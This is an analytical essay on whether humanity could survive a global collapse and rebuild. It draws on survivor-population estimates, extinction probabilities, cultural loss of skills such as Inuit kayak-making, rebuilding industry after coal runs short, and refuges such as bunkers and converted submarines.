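The grace period also depends on when people die. If a disease kills 90% of people within weeks, nearly all the food remains, and a seven-month reserve lasts the survivors almost six years. If everyone eats normally for six months and 90% then starve, one month of food is left, which would last the remaining tenth only ten months. A blackout that kills through hunger would therefore leave survivors much less food than a fast pandemic with the same death toll would.

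### How many people could live without industry

When the leftovers ran out, people would have to live on what they could grow, catch or gather. Rodriguez reports that the Earth could support perhaps 10 million hunter-gatherers, or a few billion subsistence farmers. Her highest figure is three billion, for people who ate mostly plants and farmed with very good traditional methods. A commenter points out that the source for the 10 million figure gives it as the population in 8000 BC, and that another of her sources gives 100 million as a possible number of hunter-gatherers.

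Farming would probably matter far more than foraging, since many people already do it with few industrial supplies. Of today's one to two billion subsistence farmers, half would survive the first case. Rodriguez assumes that at least a tenth of these survivors could carry on, which gives a minimum of 50–100 million people. This looks cautious. She also counts 37,000 American "preppers", 1% of the 3.7 million who say they are preparing for disaster. She guesses that 5–25% of people with no experience of farming or foraging could meet their basic needs while they learned, though learning might be harder than she expects.

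Seeds would be a problem in some places, mainly for hybrid crops such as maize. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez says that about 99% of agriculture does not produce viable seed, but that figure is much too high, because farmers in many countries replant their own wheat and rice.

After a nuclear war, the cold would make farming much harder. Rodriguez cites models in which temperatures fall by 10–30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10 °C in the Southern. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive, and says the cold would last ten years at most. Her estimate spans a factor of about a thousand, which is too wide to help much in predicting the death toll. A commenter who thinks she is too pessimistic notes that about 800 million people were alive in 1750, as many as survive the initial catastrophe in her second case. Farmers in 1750 fed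 that population without tractors or factory-made fertiliser, but they had a milder climate than survivors of a nuclear war would have, and they had farmed that way all their lives.

### Why many separate groups are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez also offers a calculation that needs no estimate of food supplies. If the survivors live in n groups, each group has a probability q of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, then:

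chance of extinction = qⁿ

She applies this to 8 million survivors, or 0.1% of the present population, and very pessimistically assumes that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| People per group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

With 800 groups the calculation is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. On average, eight of the groups would survive, and humanity needs only one.

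The table makes large groups look dangerous because it keeps q at 99% as the groups grow. A group of 100,000 people contains ten groups of 10,000. If those ten parts lived or died independently, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Using that figure instead of 99%, 80 large groups are as safe as 800 small ones. The 45% is right only if 100,000 people are no more likely to leave survivors than 10,000 are.

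Rodriguez finds a 99% chance of dying out implausible for groups that large. For the 800,000 survivors in her third case, she puts the chance that a group of 10,000 dies out at 90% at most. With 80 such groups, the chance of extinction is then about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000 her maximum is 80%, but there would be only eight of them, so the chance of extinction is 17%. The same number of survivors can therefore face very different risks, depending on how they are spread out and how far the same problems affect several groups.

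### When one cause strikes every group

Spare parts give little protection against a flood that ruins all of them, and survivor groups have the same weakness. Rodriguez warns that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked, but she doesn't estimate by how much. A simple correction is to add a probability c that one cause kills every group:

chance of extinction = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

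If c is 5% and there are 800 groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out rises from 0.03% to 5.03%, and nearly all of that risk comes from c. With 80 groups, it rises from 45% to about 47%. Adding more groups can never bring it below 5%.

Rodriguez gives reasons to think the links between groups' fates would be weak. People would travel much less, so a disease would be less likely to reach everyone. Some groups would consist mainly of farmers and others of lawyers, and a few might happen to be immune to a particular infection. A drought or hurricane would hit one region at a time. But the cold after a nuclear war would affect every group to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too shocked and distrustful to cooperate. The links would be much stronger if people could farm in only one part of the world, because a single war or disaster there might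 kill all the survivors.

Not knowing how hard life would be has the same effect as a shared cause. For example, there might be a 90% chance that each of 800 groups has a 90% risk of dying out, and a 10% chance that conditions are so much worse that each has a 99.99% risk. Extinction is practically impossible in the first case but has a 92% probability in the second, so the overall chance is about 9%. Averaging the two risks first gives 91% per group, which makes the probability of extinction 0.91⁸⁰⁰, a number with more than 30 zeros after the decimal point. Such tiny probabilities are therefore believable only if we are almost certain that the world would not be much harsher than expected.

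### How few people would be enough

The *minimum viable population* is the smallest population that could persist and grow. Rodriguez puts it at 100–1,000 people, about one in ten million of those alive today, provided there are enough of both sexes. Her figure mainly reflects genetic risks. In a very small population, relatives have children together, and more of those children inherit two copies of a harmful gene. A commenter points out that biologists usually also account for natural disasters, which raises the number. This helps explain why she puts the point of even odds at tens of thousands of survivors or slightly fewer, rather than at 1,000.

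A population below the minimum could still recover. Rodriguez cites the roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600–800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew by an average of about 1.5% a year. This is good evidence that inbreeding need not stop a population from growing, but weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because these communities lived and traded among much larger populations.

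In the third case the survivors might be too scattered to form viable groups. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, the 80,000 bands would be about 40 km apart. Bands of 100 would be about 130 km apart. People can walk either distance within a week or so, if there is no sea in the way and they know where to go.

Rodriguez thinks many groups of survivors would meet by chance because they would be drawn to the same rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Others could find each other by lighting fires on high ground or getting a radio working. Her main worry is that people would avoid strangers for fear of violence or infection. She expects this for months or years, but thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all keep apart for a generation. This seems right, since only ten groups of ten people would have to join to reach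 the bottom of her range.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

Humans have already survived a long series of eruptions, droughts and diseases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use that record to work out how large the natural risk of extinction could be. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is:

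e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 87,000 risk of extinction each year would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1 in 14,000 risk would have less than one chance in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Extending the record to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

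A long record of survival might reflect luck, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that people had to reach some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits loosen to at most about 1 in 53,000 and 1 in 12,000. The change is small because a species facing a high risk of extinction would have to take the step early, before it died out, so its scientists would find only a short record of survival.

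The record would be useless only if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. They think this is unlikely, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before these became widespread in Europe.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Our ancestors faced no nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or industrial climate change, so we can't infer from their survival how dangerous these are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower odds would mean an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit.

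Some natural dangers may also have grown. For example, aeroplanes can now carry a new disease to every continent within days.

Humans survived nearly all of the 200,000 years without engines or power stations, which shows that they can live without industry, provided they have the skills and wild food that early humans had. The industrial age is far too short to give similar reassurance about civilisation. Applying the same formula and 10% threshold to about 250 years of industry rules out only a yearly risk of collapse above about 1 in 110.

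### Would there still be wild food?

Early humans hunted in a world of a few million people. One commenter on Rodriguez's post argues that billions of starving people would eat the most useful wild plants and animals to extinction before their numbers fell. The land might then support far fewer foragers than it did 10,000 years ago.

This is a serious objection to relying on hunting and gathering. If overhunting cut the number of foragers the Earth could support from 10 million to 100,000, the population would be close to the range in which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes likely. Hungry people would also overhunt on every continent, so distance would not protect separate groups from the problem. But overhunting threatens humanity's survival only if farming, herding and fishing fail nearly everywhere too. Another commenter counts about a billion cattle, a billion sheep, 700 million pigs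 and 450 million goats, and estimates that they could supply hundreds of billions of person-days of food. Every hundred billion person-days would feed 800 million people for about four months.

Wildlife would suffer most in a slow famine, because many hungry people would still be alive to hunt it. A sudden catastrophe that left 800,000 people alive would probably harm it much less.

### Unattended reactors and fallout

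The world has around 440 civilian nuclear power reactors. Operators can stop the reaction quickly, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Many plants cool it with pumps powered by the grid or backup generators. If both power sources failed, the fuel could melt and release radioactive material.

Rodriguez says she doesn't know how likely such failures would be, but guesses that they would not be widespread. She reports that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 contaminated just under 60,000 square miles (about 155,000 km²). As a rough upper bound, if every reactor did the same and none of the contaminated areas overlapped, they would cover nearly half of the world's land. But the areas would overlap a great deal because reactors are clustered, and only a small part of the land around Chernobyl was ever radioactive enough to kill people quickly. As one commenter says,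 an accident that nobody tried to control might be worse. Even so, most of the harm would probably be cancers over several decades, which would shorten many lives but not prevent people from having children.

Fallout from the bombs themselves would be more dangerous at first. Rodriguez cites an estimate that a war with 10,000 megatonnes of explosives would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatonnes, so she scales the figure down to 7.5%. Billions of people could live on that much land if it included the big cities. But fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. People with shelter and stored water could wait out the worst of it.

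Reactors and fallout could kill many more people and make some good farmland unusable. But neither would plausibly kill everyone, because large areas, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, are far from any power reactor or likely target.

### Repeated shocks and further wars

Rodriguez's conclusions cover only extinction that follows fairly directly from the collapse, so they leave out a second catastrophe. Small groups could also have repeated bad luck. A group with a 10% chance of dying out each decade has an 88% chance of dying out within 200 years, which is close to the highest figure she accepts for groups of 10,000.

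Growth is the best protection against local shocks. A population that grew by 1.5% a year would be about 20 times larger after 200 years and could have spread to many new places. The danger from bad harvests and storms is therefore greatest in the first few decades. Rodriguez adds that natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's people in 1931, the deadliest year for such disasters in the past century. Small, poor groups would be more vulnerable, but such disasters would not strike them all at once.

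War is harder to dismiss. Rodriguez expects fighting to die down once the remaining supplies are enough for those still alive. Several commenters reply that groups also fight for revenge or power, or because each fears the other will attack first. One of them points out that Rodriguez expects the fighting to reduce four billion survivors to 10–100 million, but her extinction calculation for that case starts with all four billion. If it starts with 10 million people in groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 23,000. Correcting the mistake therefore changes little, as long as the groups' fates are independent.

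Nuclear or biological weapons could threaten all the surviving groups at once. If wars or engineered diseases brought a 1% chance of killing everyone in each decade, the chance over 200 years would be 18%, and having more groups would not reduce it. Rodriguez thinks that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons. A commenter answers that this difficulty would protect them only until they recovered, and that some groups might regain the weapons before anyone had restored laws or treaties to restrain their use.

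## How skills are lost and industry rebuilt

Survivors who got through the first years would wear out the tools they had inherited and have to make new ones, which takes practised people as well as materials. Someone who found only a harpoon, for example, would learn very little from it about how the Central Inuit caught seals in winter. Boyd and colleagues describe the method. A hunter broke the ice over a seal's breathing hole and sniffed it to check that a seal still used it. After feeling the hole's shape with a curved piece of antler, the hunter covered most of it with snow, laid a bit of down across the gap and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down stirred, the hunter drove the harpoon in with full body weight and held the line until the seal tired.

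Making tools can take as much practice as using them. Stout (2005) stresses how much the stone-workers of Langda, in Indonesian New Guinea, rely on others to learn their craft. An apprenticeship there may last five years or more.

### The lost explorers

Explorers have often starved in places where local people lived well. Boyd and colleagues treat these disasters as natural experiments. The explorers were as intelligent as the local people and often better equipped, so they mainly lacked local knowledge.

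Sir John Franklin's men, trapped at King William Island, had two years to learn how the Inuit lived there. According to Boyd in *Culture*, all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them. Roald Amundsen's crew later survived on the same island after learning from the Inuit.

The comparison between Amundsen and Franklin is imperfect because Amundsen had only six companions, whereas about 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships. Boyd and colleagues describe the island as rich in animals but the wider region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the Inuit there lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed a hundred extra men in one place.

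Boyd and colleagues briefly mention the Burke and Wills expedition as a similar case. Robert Burke and William Wills left Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia. On the way back, in April 1861, they and John King reached their depot at Cooper Creek a few hours after the men waiting there had left. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, other researchers have concluded from the expedition that neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the desert was enough for survival.

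The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with spore cases that can be ground into flour. The explorers began to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but they grew steadily weaker even though they ate plenty of it. John Earl and Barry McCleary argued in *Mystery of the poisoned expedition* (1994) that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the explorers had not prepared it in the way that made it safe. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King joined the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

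Rodriguez lists this expedition among those in which everyone died, but King survived, and his survival strengthens the case. He was in the same country with the same equipment as the men who died, and he lived because he stayed with people who knew what to eat there.

### How the Polar Inuit lost the kayak

A community can also lose skills that its ancestors had. Two explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland in 1853 and 1861 found that the Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They couldn't hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the many fish in local streams.

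Boyd and colleagues blame an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, which left nothing to copy. People remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not work out how to make them.

The skills came back with a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in Canada. According to *Living in an oasis* (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues, 2018), their leader, Qillarsuaq, had left his home in the south of the island after a killing in the early 1840s, and fled north after committing a second murder. He reached the Polar Inuit in the early 1860s. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) quotes one of the about 16 migrants, who recalled teaching their hosts to build entrance tunnels, shoot with bows, spear fish and hunt from kayaks. The migrants adopted the local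 sledge because it was better than theirs.

The epidemic may not explain the loss. Hastrup and colleagues report that bows, leisters and kayaks were already missing when Europeans first met the Polar Inuit in 1817 or 1818, and they date the loss to a long period of isolation. An epidemic in the 1820s could not have caused it, though an earlier one might have. Boyd and colleagues also point out that the population grew after the tools returned. This is weak evidence that the tools caused the growth, because diseases brought by foreigners had probably helped shrink the population beforehand.

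Still, people went without these tools for at least 44 years and took them up as soon as somebody showed them how, so they can hardly have abandoned the tools for being useless.

### Why small groups might lose difficult skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a mathematical explanation that does not need an epidemic. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist and one of Boyd's co-authors, assumes that skills pass between generations like this:

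1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group.
2. Most learners end up worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment.
3. The next generation copies whoever is now the best.

The average skill then changes in each generation by:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| α | How far the most common result of copying falls short of the expert's skill |
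| β | How widely the results vary from one learner to another |
| N | The number of learners who share knowledge with one another |
| ln N | The natural logarithm of N, which grows slowly as N grows |
| 0.577 | Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve Henrich uses for learners' results |

That curve, the Gumbel distribution, has a long tail of unusually good results. In a group of N learners, the best one is on average β × ln N above the group's average, so a larger group has a better expert to copy. If N is large enough, this advantage outweighs the errors in copying. The critical number of learners is:

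N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose that building a kayak has an α of 8 and a β of 1, in arbitrary units of skill. The critical number is e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill changes by −8 + 0.577 + 8.294, a rise of 0.87 per generation. With 800, it falls by 0.74 per generation.

| Skill | Critical number of learners | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 | Change with 200 |
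| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult (α = 8, β = 1) | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 | −2.12 |
| Easier (α = 5, β = 1) | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 | +0.88 |

The same fall in population can therefore ruin a difficult craft while an easier one keeps improving. As the difficult craft declines, Henrich expects people to settle for tools that are simpler to copy.

The last column matters for survivors of a catastrophe. Henrich counts only about a fifth of a population as learners of a given skill, because he excludes children and the oldest adults, and because men and women often do different work. A group of 1,000 people would therefore have about 200 learners. A group that size could avoid the worst effects of inbreeding, but in this example it would lose the difficult skill unless it kept in touch with other groups. Groups that visit and teach one another count as a single pool of learners.

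### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People had walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, of whom perhaps 800 were learners. They had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

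The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some of their tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, perhaps along with the warm clothing that people had used them to make. Over the same period, stone tools became smaller and finer. This is consistent with the model, in which simple skills can improve while difficult ones decline.

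Read (2006) argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the work they did. He thinks people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food, or adopted other technology, than because they lack experts to copy. Henrich's best evidence against this comes from Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where foragers lived in a similar but colder climate. They used bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

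*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes the model's assumptions. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best expert. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, larger groups were no more skilled than smaller ones. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people would switch to simpler tools as their skill declined. A village that loses some people and sees its daily net catch fall from 100 fish to 90 may still prefer nets to hand lines. It also has fewer people to feed, and its remaining fishers could practise more.

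Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people usually start by copying their parents and then copy others who do better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If only a tenth of learning is from the best expert, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical number stays the same. However, this result assumes that people who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose some, the critical number would probably be larger.

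Field evidence for a link between population size and toolkits is mixed. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support one. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population density did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, the larger groups had more tools and more complex ones. Survivors of a modern collapse would mostly be farmers, so this result may be more relevant to them.

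Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies counted everyone in a group, when what matters is how many people share knowledge. This is a fair point, but that number is much harder to measure, which makes the theory hard to test. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or improved difficult skills better than small ones. The general idea that isolated groups lose difficult skills more easily seems sound, but the critical numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured α and β for a real craft such as kayak-building.

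The Tasmanian losses were also slow. Bone tools declined over about 4,500 years, or some 180 generations. Survivors who lost skills that slowly would have plenty of time to find other groups or increase their numbers. The sudden death of a community's few experts is a much more urgent danger.

### Could people learn from books?

Rodriguez thinks survivors of a modern collapse would do better than the lost explorers because they would have books. To check, she searched the *SAS Survival Handbook*, a best-selling guide to wilderness survival, for the facts that Henrich says would have saved the explorers. She found almost all of them easily, and close substitutes for the rest.

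She also expects leftover tools to spare people the hardest tasks. Somebody with a lighter doesn't need to rub sticks together to make fire, and somebody with a tarpaulin, a knife and some rope can put up a shelter quickly. Survivors could practise the remaining skills during the grace period, while they lived on stored food.

The test was too easy in one respect, because Henrich had already told Rodriguez what to look for. Burke's party knew that nardoo was edible and had watched people eat it. They didn't know that the preparation mattered, so even with the right book they might not have looked up how to prepare it.

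*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A person can recognise a bicycle without being able to ride one. A book can describe a movement, but readers still have to practise it and notice their mistakes, some of which take much longer to show up than others.

| Task | When a beginner discovers a mistake |
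| --- | --- |
| Lighting a stove | Within minutes |
| Sewing a winter coat | On the first cold, windy day |
| Growing wheat | Months later, at harvest |
| Preparing an unfamiliar plant | Perhaps after weeks of illness |

If a stove and a wheat crop each took ten attempts to get right, a beginner could master the stove in an afternoon but would need about ten years to learn to grow wheat. Books are therefore most useful for tasks that give quick results. For farming, survivors would be much safer with an experienced neighbour.

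Even experts struggle to work from written instructions alone. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using only published papers, and every laboratory that got a laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Some essential knowledge never gets written down because nobody knows it matters. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. Most of the experienced workers had left, and the first new batches were faulty. According to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern cleaning removed it, and the original workers had not known they needed it.

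Many specialists would survive a catastrophe, but small communities might not have the ones they need. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a particular job, such as making optical glass. About 80 of 800,000 survivors would have the skill, but a random group of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them, and a group of 10,000 about a 63% chance. Travel and radio could therefore help preserve skills by connecting villages with specialists elsewhere.

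Rodriguez's reply is convincing about bare survival. Boiling water and building shelters are fairly easy to learn from a book, and at least a billion people already know how to farm. The reply is less convincing about industry, which depends on many more skills that take years to learn.

### What survivors would have to make first

Lewis Dartnell, who helped to supervise Rodriguez's study, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a guide to rebuilding. He puts food, clean water and shelter first, then concentrates on a few basic materials because people can use them to make many other things.

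| Material | How people could make it | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charcoal | Heat wood with very little air | Fires hot enough to smelt iron |
| Quicklime | Roast limestone or seashells at about 900 °C | Mortar, improving soil, making glass |
| Potash and soda | Wash the ashes of plants or seaweed | Soap, glass, paper |
| Iron and steel | Reforge scrap, and later smelt ore | Ploughs, engines, machine tools |
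| Sulphuric acid | Burn sulphur, then react the gas with more oxygen and water | Fertiliser and many other chemicals |

These materials depend on one another. Making quicklime takes a kiln and fuel, making glass takes lime and soda, and most of the chemistry requires glass vessels. Survivors could at first salvage what they need, since a ruined city contains more refined steel, copper and glass than a small population could use in many years. They could also skip some historical stages. For example, people who know that germs cause disease can wash their hands with soap long before they can make antibiotics.

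Dartnell illustrates how hard it is to start with raw materials using the example of the designer Thomas Thwaites, who tried to make a cheap electric toaster from materials he dug up himself. When he plugged it into the mains, it worked for about five seconds before the heating element melted. Thwaites was working alone, but he had shops, trains and a power grid to help him, and a toaster is much simpler than a tractor or a factory that makes tractors.

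### Would there be enough coal?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover, even after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so it seems unlikely that survivors would go without it for long. They would also have crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years.

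Industry's recovery is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. MacAskill replies that survivors would know it was possible and would have machines to take apart and copy. This would give them an advantage over eighteenth-century inventors, who didn't know which of their ideas would work. But copying is much easier with a water pump than with a computer chip, whose parts are too small to see and whose factory is one of the most complicated things people have built.

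MacAskill's main worry about rebuilding industry is a shortage of fuel. Britain industrialised using coal that miners could reach with simple tools, but much of the world's most accessible coal is already gone. If people keep burning coal and civilisation collapses a few centuries from now, the survivors might have little left that they could reach. He sees this as a reason, besides climate change, to leave coal in the ground.

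Plenty of coal still remains for a small population. Britain mined roughly 60 million tonnes in 1850, and a single opencast mine in Wyoming has produced more than that in one year. But survivors would have to live near such a mine and remove the soil and rock above the coal without giant excavators.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. Suppose a hectare of managed woodland yields one tonne of charcoal a year, and smelting a tonne of iron takes one tonne of charcoal. Ten million people who each needed 10 kg of new iron a year would then need 100,000 hectares of woodland, a square about 32 km across. At the same rate, the 1.3 billion tonnes of iron that blast furnaces now make each year would need an area equal to about a third of the world's forests.

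A shortage of coal would therefore do more to limit the size of a new industrial economy than to prevent one. In the essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), Dartnell concluded that industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best. He thought it was most likely to succeed in regions with large forests and fast rivers, such as parts of Canada and Scandinavia, where people could generate hydroelectricity.

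### Why a modern collapse could be worse

Luke Kemp is less hopeful, and compares modern society to a ladder without its lower rungs. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he studies the fall of states and empires over some 5,000 years. He calls them Goliaths because a few people dominated the rest, often by controlling stores of grain and the best weapons. Many ordinary people were better off after these states fell, since they no longer paid taxes or fought in their rulers' wars. Skeletons suggest that people grew taller after the fall of Rome.

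He doesn't expect a modern collapse to be as mild. In the past, rulers fighting to keep power had swords or muskets, while some now have nuclear weapons. Most people now depend on specialists and, as he illustrates with the ladder, could not easily go back to farming. The threats have grown too. A regional temperature change of about 1 °C contributed to some earlier collapses, whereas the whole world could now warm by 3 °C.

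Earlier societies also depended on specialists to some extent. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) how the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Potters across the Channel still used it, so the knowledge was nearby, but Britain had lost the trade that let a potter earn a living. Similarly, a village of 1,000 survivors might include an excellent engineer but need that person to grow food.

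But people without wheel-made pottery could eat from cruder pots. A modern city that loses water, power and food deliveries has no such substitute. Kemp's argument is therefore strong evidence that a collapse would kill a larger share of people than earlier ones did, especially in cities. It is weaker evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild, because even a 90% death toll would leave 800 million people alive.

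### A model of repeated collapse

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures for civilisation, each lasting 1,000 years. Their model works as follows:

1. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year, while resources shrink by a fixed amount.
2. Civilisation collapses if resources run out or a random disaster strikes.
3. Some fraction of technology survives, and nothing happens for a set number of years.
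4. A set fraction of the original resources then returns, and growth resumes.

Over 200 runs of each future with slightly different numbers, civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the future.

Most of these numbers were chosen to fit stories about each future, and the paper states that the values governing recovery do not come from observation. In the least active future, called Living with the Land, civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then stays inactive for 100 years, recovers 60 units, and uses them up in 24 years. Repeating this cycle for the rest of the 1,000 years gives 384 active years, almost exactly the 38% reported in the paper.

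Several of the findings follow directly from the assumptions:

- Civilisation always recovers, because the model has no way for it to fail to. It cannot tell us how likely recovery is.
- Two futures never collapse, because in both of them resources never shrink and disasters never happen.
- The amount of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results. In the model, technology cannot help people to find resources or recover faster, so losing it does no harm.

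Blanco and colleagues conclude that using resources more slowly and recovering more of them after a collapse are usually the most effective ways to keep civilisation active. This conclusion depends partly on the range of values they tried. In Living with the Land, halving the delay raises the active share from 38% to 48%, the same increase as doubling the resources that return.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that stores of seeds and knowledge would help in the same way as recovered resources. Their examples include the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples. Survivors would need to know about the vault, reach it by sea and find out which seeds would grow at home. The researchers recognise this problem and warn that people who can't understand what earlier generations left them may take a long time to use it.

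## Refuges, islands and local substitutes

A *refuge* is a place chosen or built so that some people survive a catastrophe that kills most others, unlike the Svalbard vault, which stores only seeds. Governments can also prepare the places where people already live by storing fuel and food and finding local substitutes for imports.

### What a new bunker would add

The economist Robin Hanson argued that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would noticeably improve humanity's chances of surviving several kinds of catastrophe. Because 100 people could not run an industrial society, he suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools.

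Beckstead (2014), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is sceptical of refuges. A bunker makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Many disasters don't meet all three conditions, because they would kill people in bunkers too, leave plenty of survivors elsewhere, or damage the environment for far longer than a bunker's supplies would last.

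The world already has many refuges. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population. One American company says 10,000 people have access to its private shelters, which it designs to last between six months and five years. More than 100 peoples live without industry and have little contact with outsiders who might infect them.

Most Swiss shelters are cellars with little food in them. Beckstead cites press reports that they hold 4.5 months of food and fuel, but the journalists probably confused the shelters with the national reserves, which hold 4.5 months of petrol and diesel.

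A bunker would add almost nothing to the world's food, since a year's supply for 1,000 people is less than a millionth of present reserves. The bunker's advantage would be that starving people outside might not find it or be able to get in. Beckstead replies that an armed group defending a grain store could survive in the same way. He thinks a more promising argument for bunkers is that they would keep food, tools and skilled people together while other survivors were scattered.

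If a catastrophe leaves hundreds of groups alive elsewhere, a bunker does little to prevent extinction. It matters mainly if the people inside could survive something that kills everyone else. If such an event had a 5% chance of happening, and people in the bunker had a 20% chance of surviving it, the bunker would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. That would be a large benefit, but nobody knows either probability. Beckstead could think of only two candidates, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt, and he doubted that either would kill everyone outside the bunker.

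Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) point out in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* that an underground refuge would also overheat unless it could pass heat to the surface, groundwater, rock or ice. A hundred resting people give off about 10 kilowatts of body heat, and lighting adds more.

### Submarines

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) proposes turning old missile submarines into refuges. A submarine can hide, move away from danger and make its own oxygen and fresh water, and the surrounding sea keeps it cool.

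Their main example is the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155 and carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles with supplies would free 1,416 tonnes:

1,416,000 kg ÷ (155 people × 5 kg a day) = 1,827 days, or about five years

This estimate is based on weight and leaves out space. Missiles are denser than food, so the room they take up would hold only perhaps 900 tonnes of dry provisions, enough for about three years. But 5 kg a day is generous, since 600 grams of dry rice provides 2,100 kilocalories. If people lived mostly on rice, the food could last much longer than five years.

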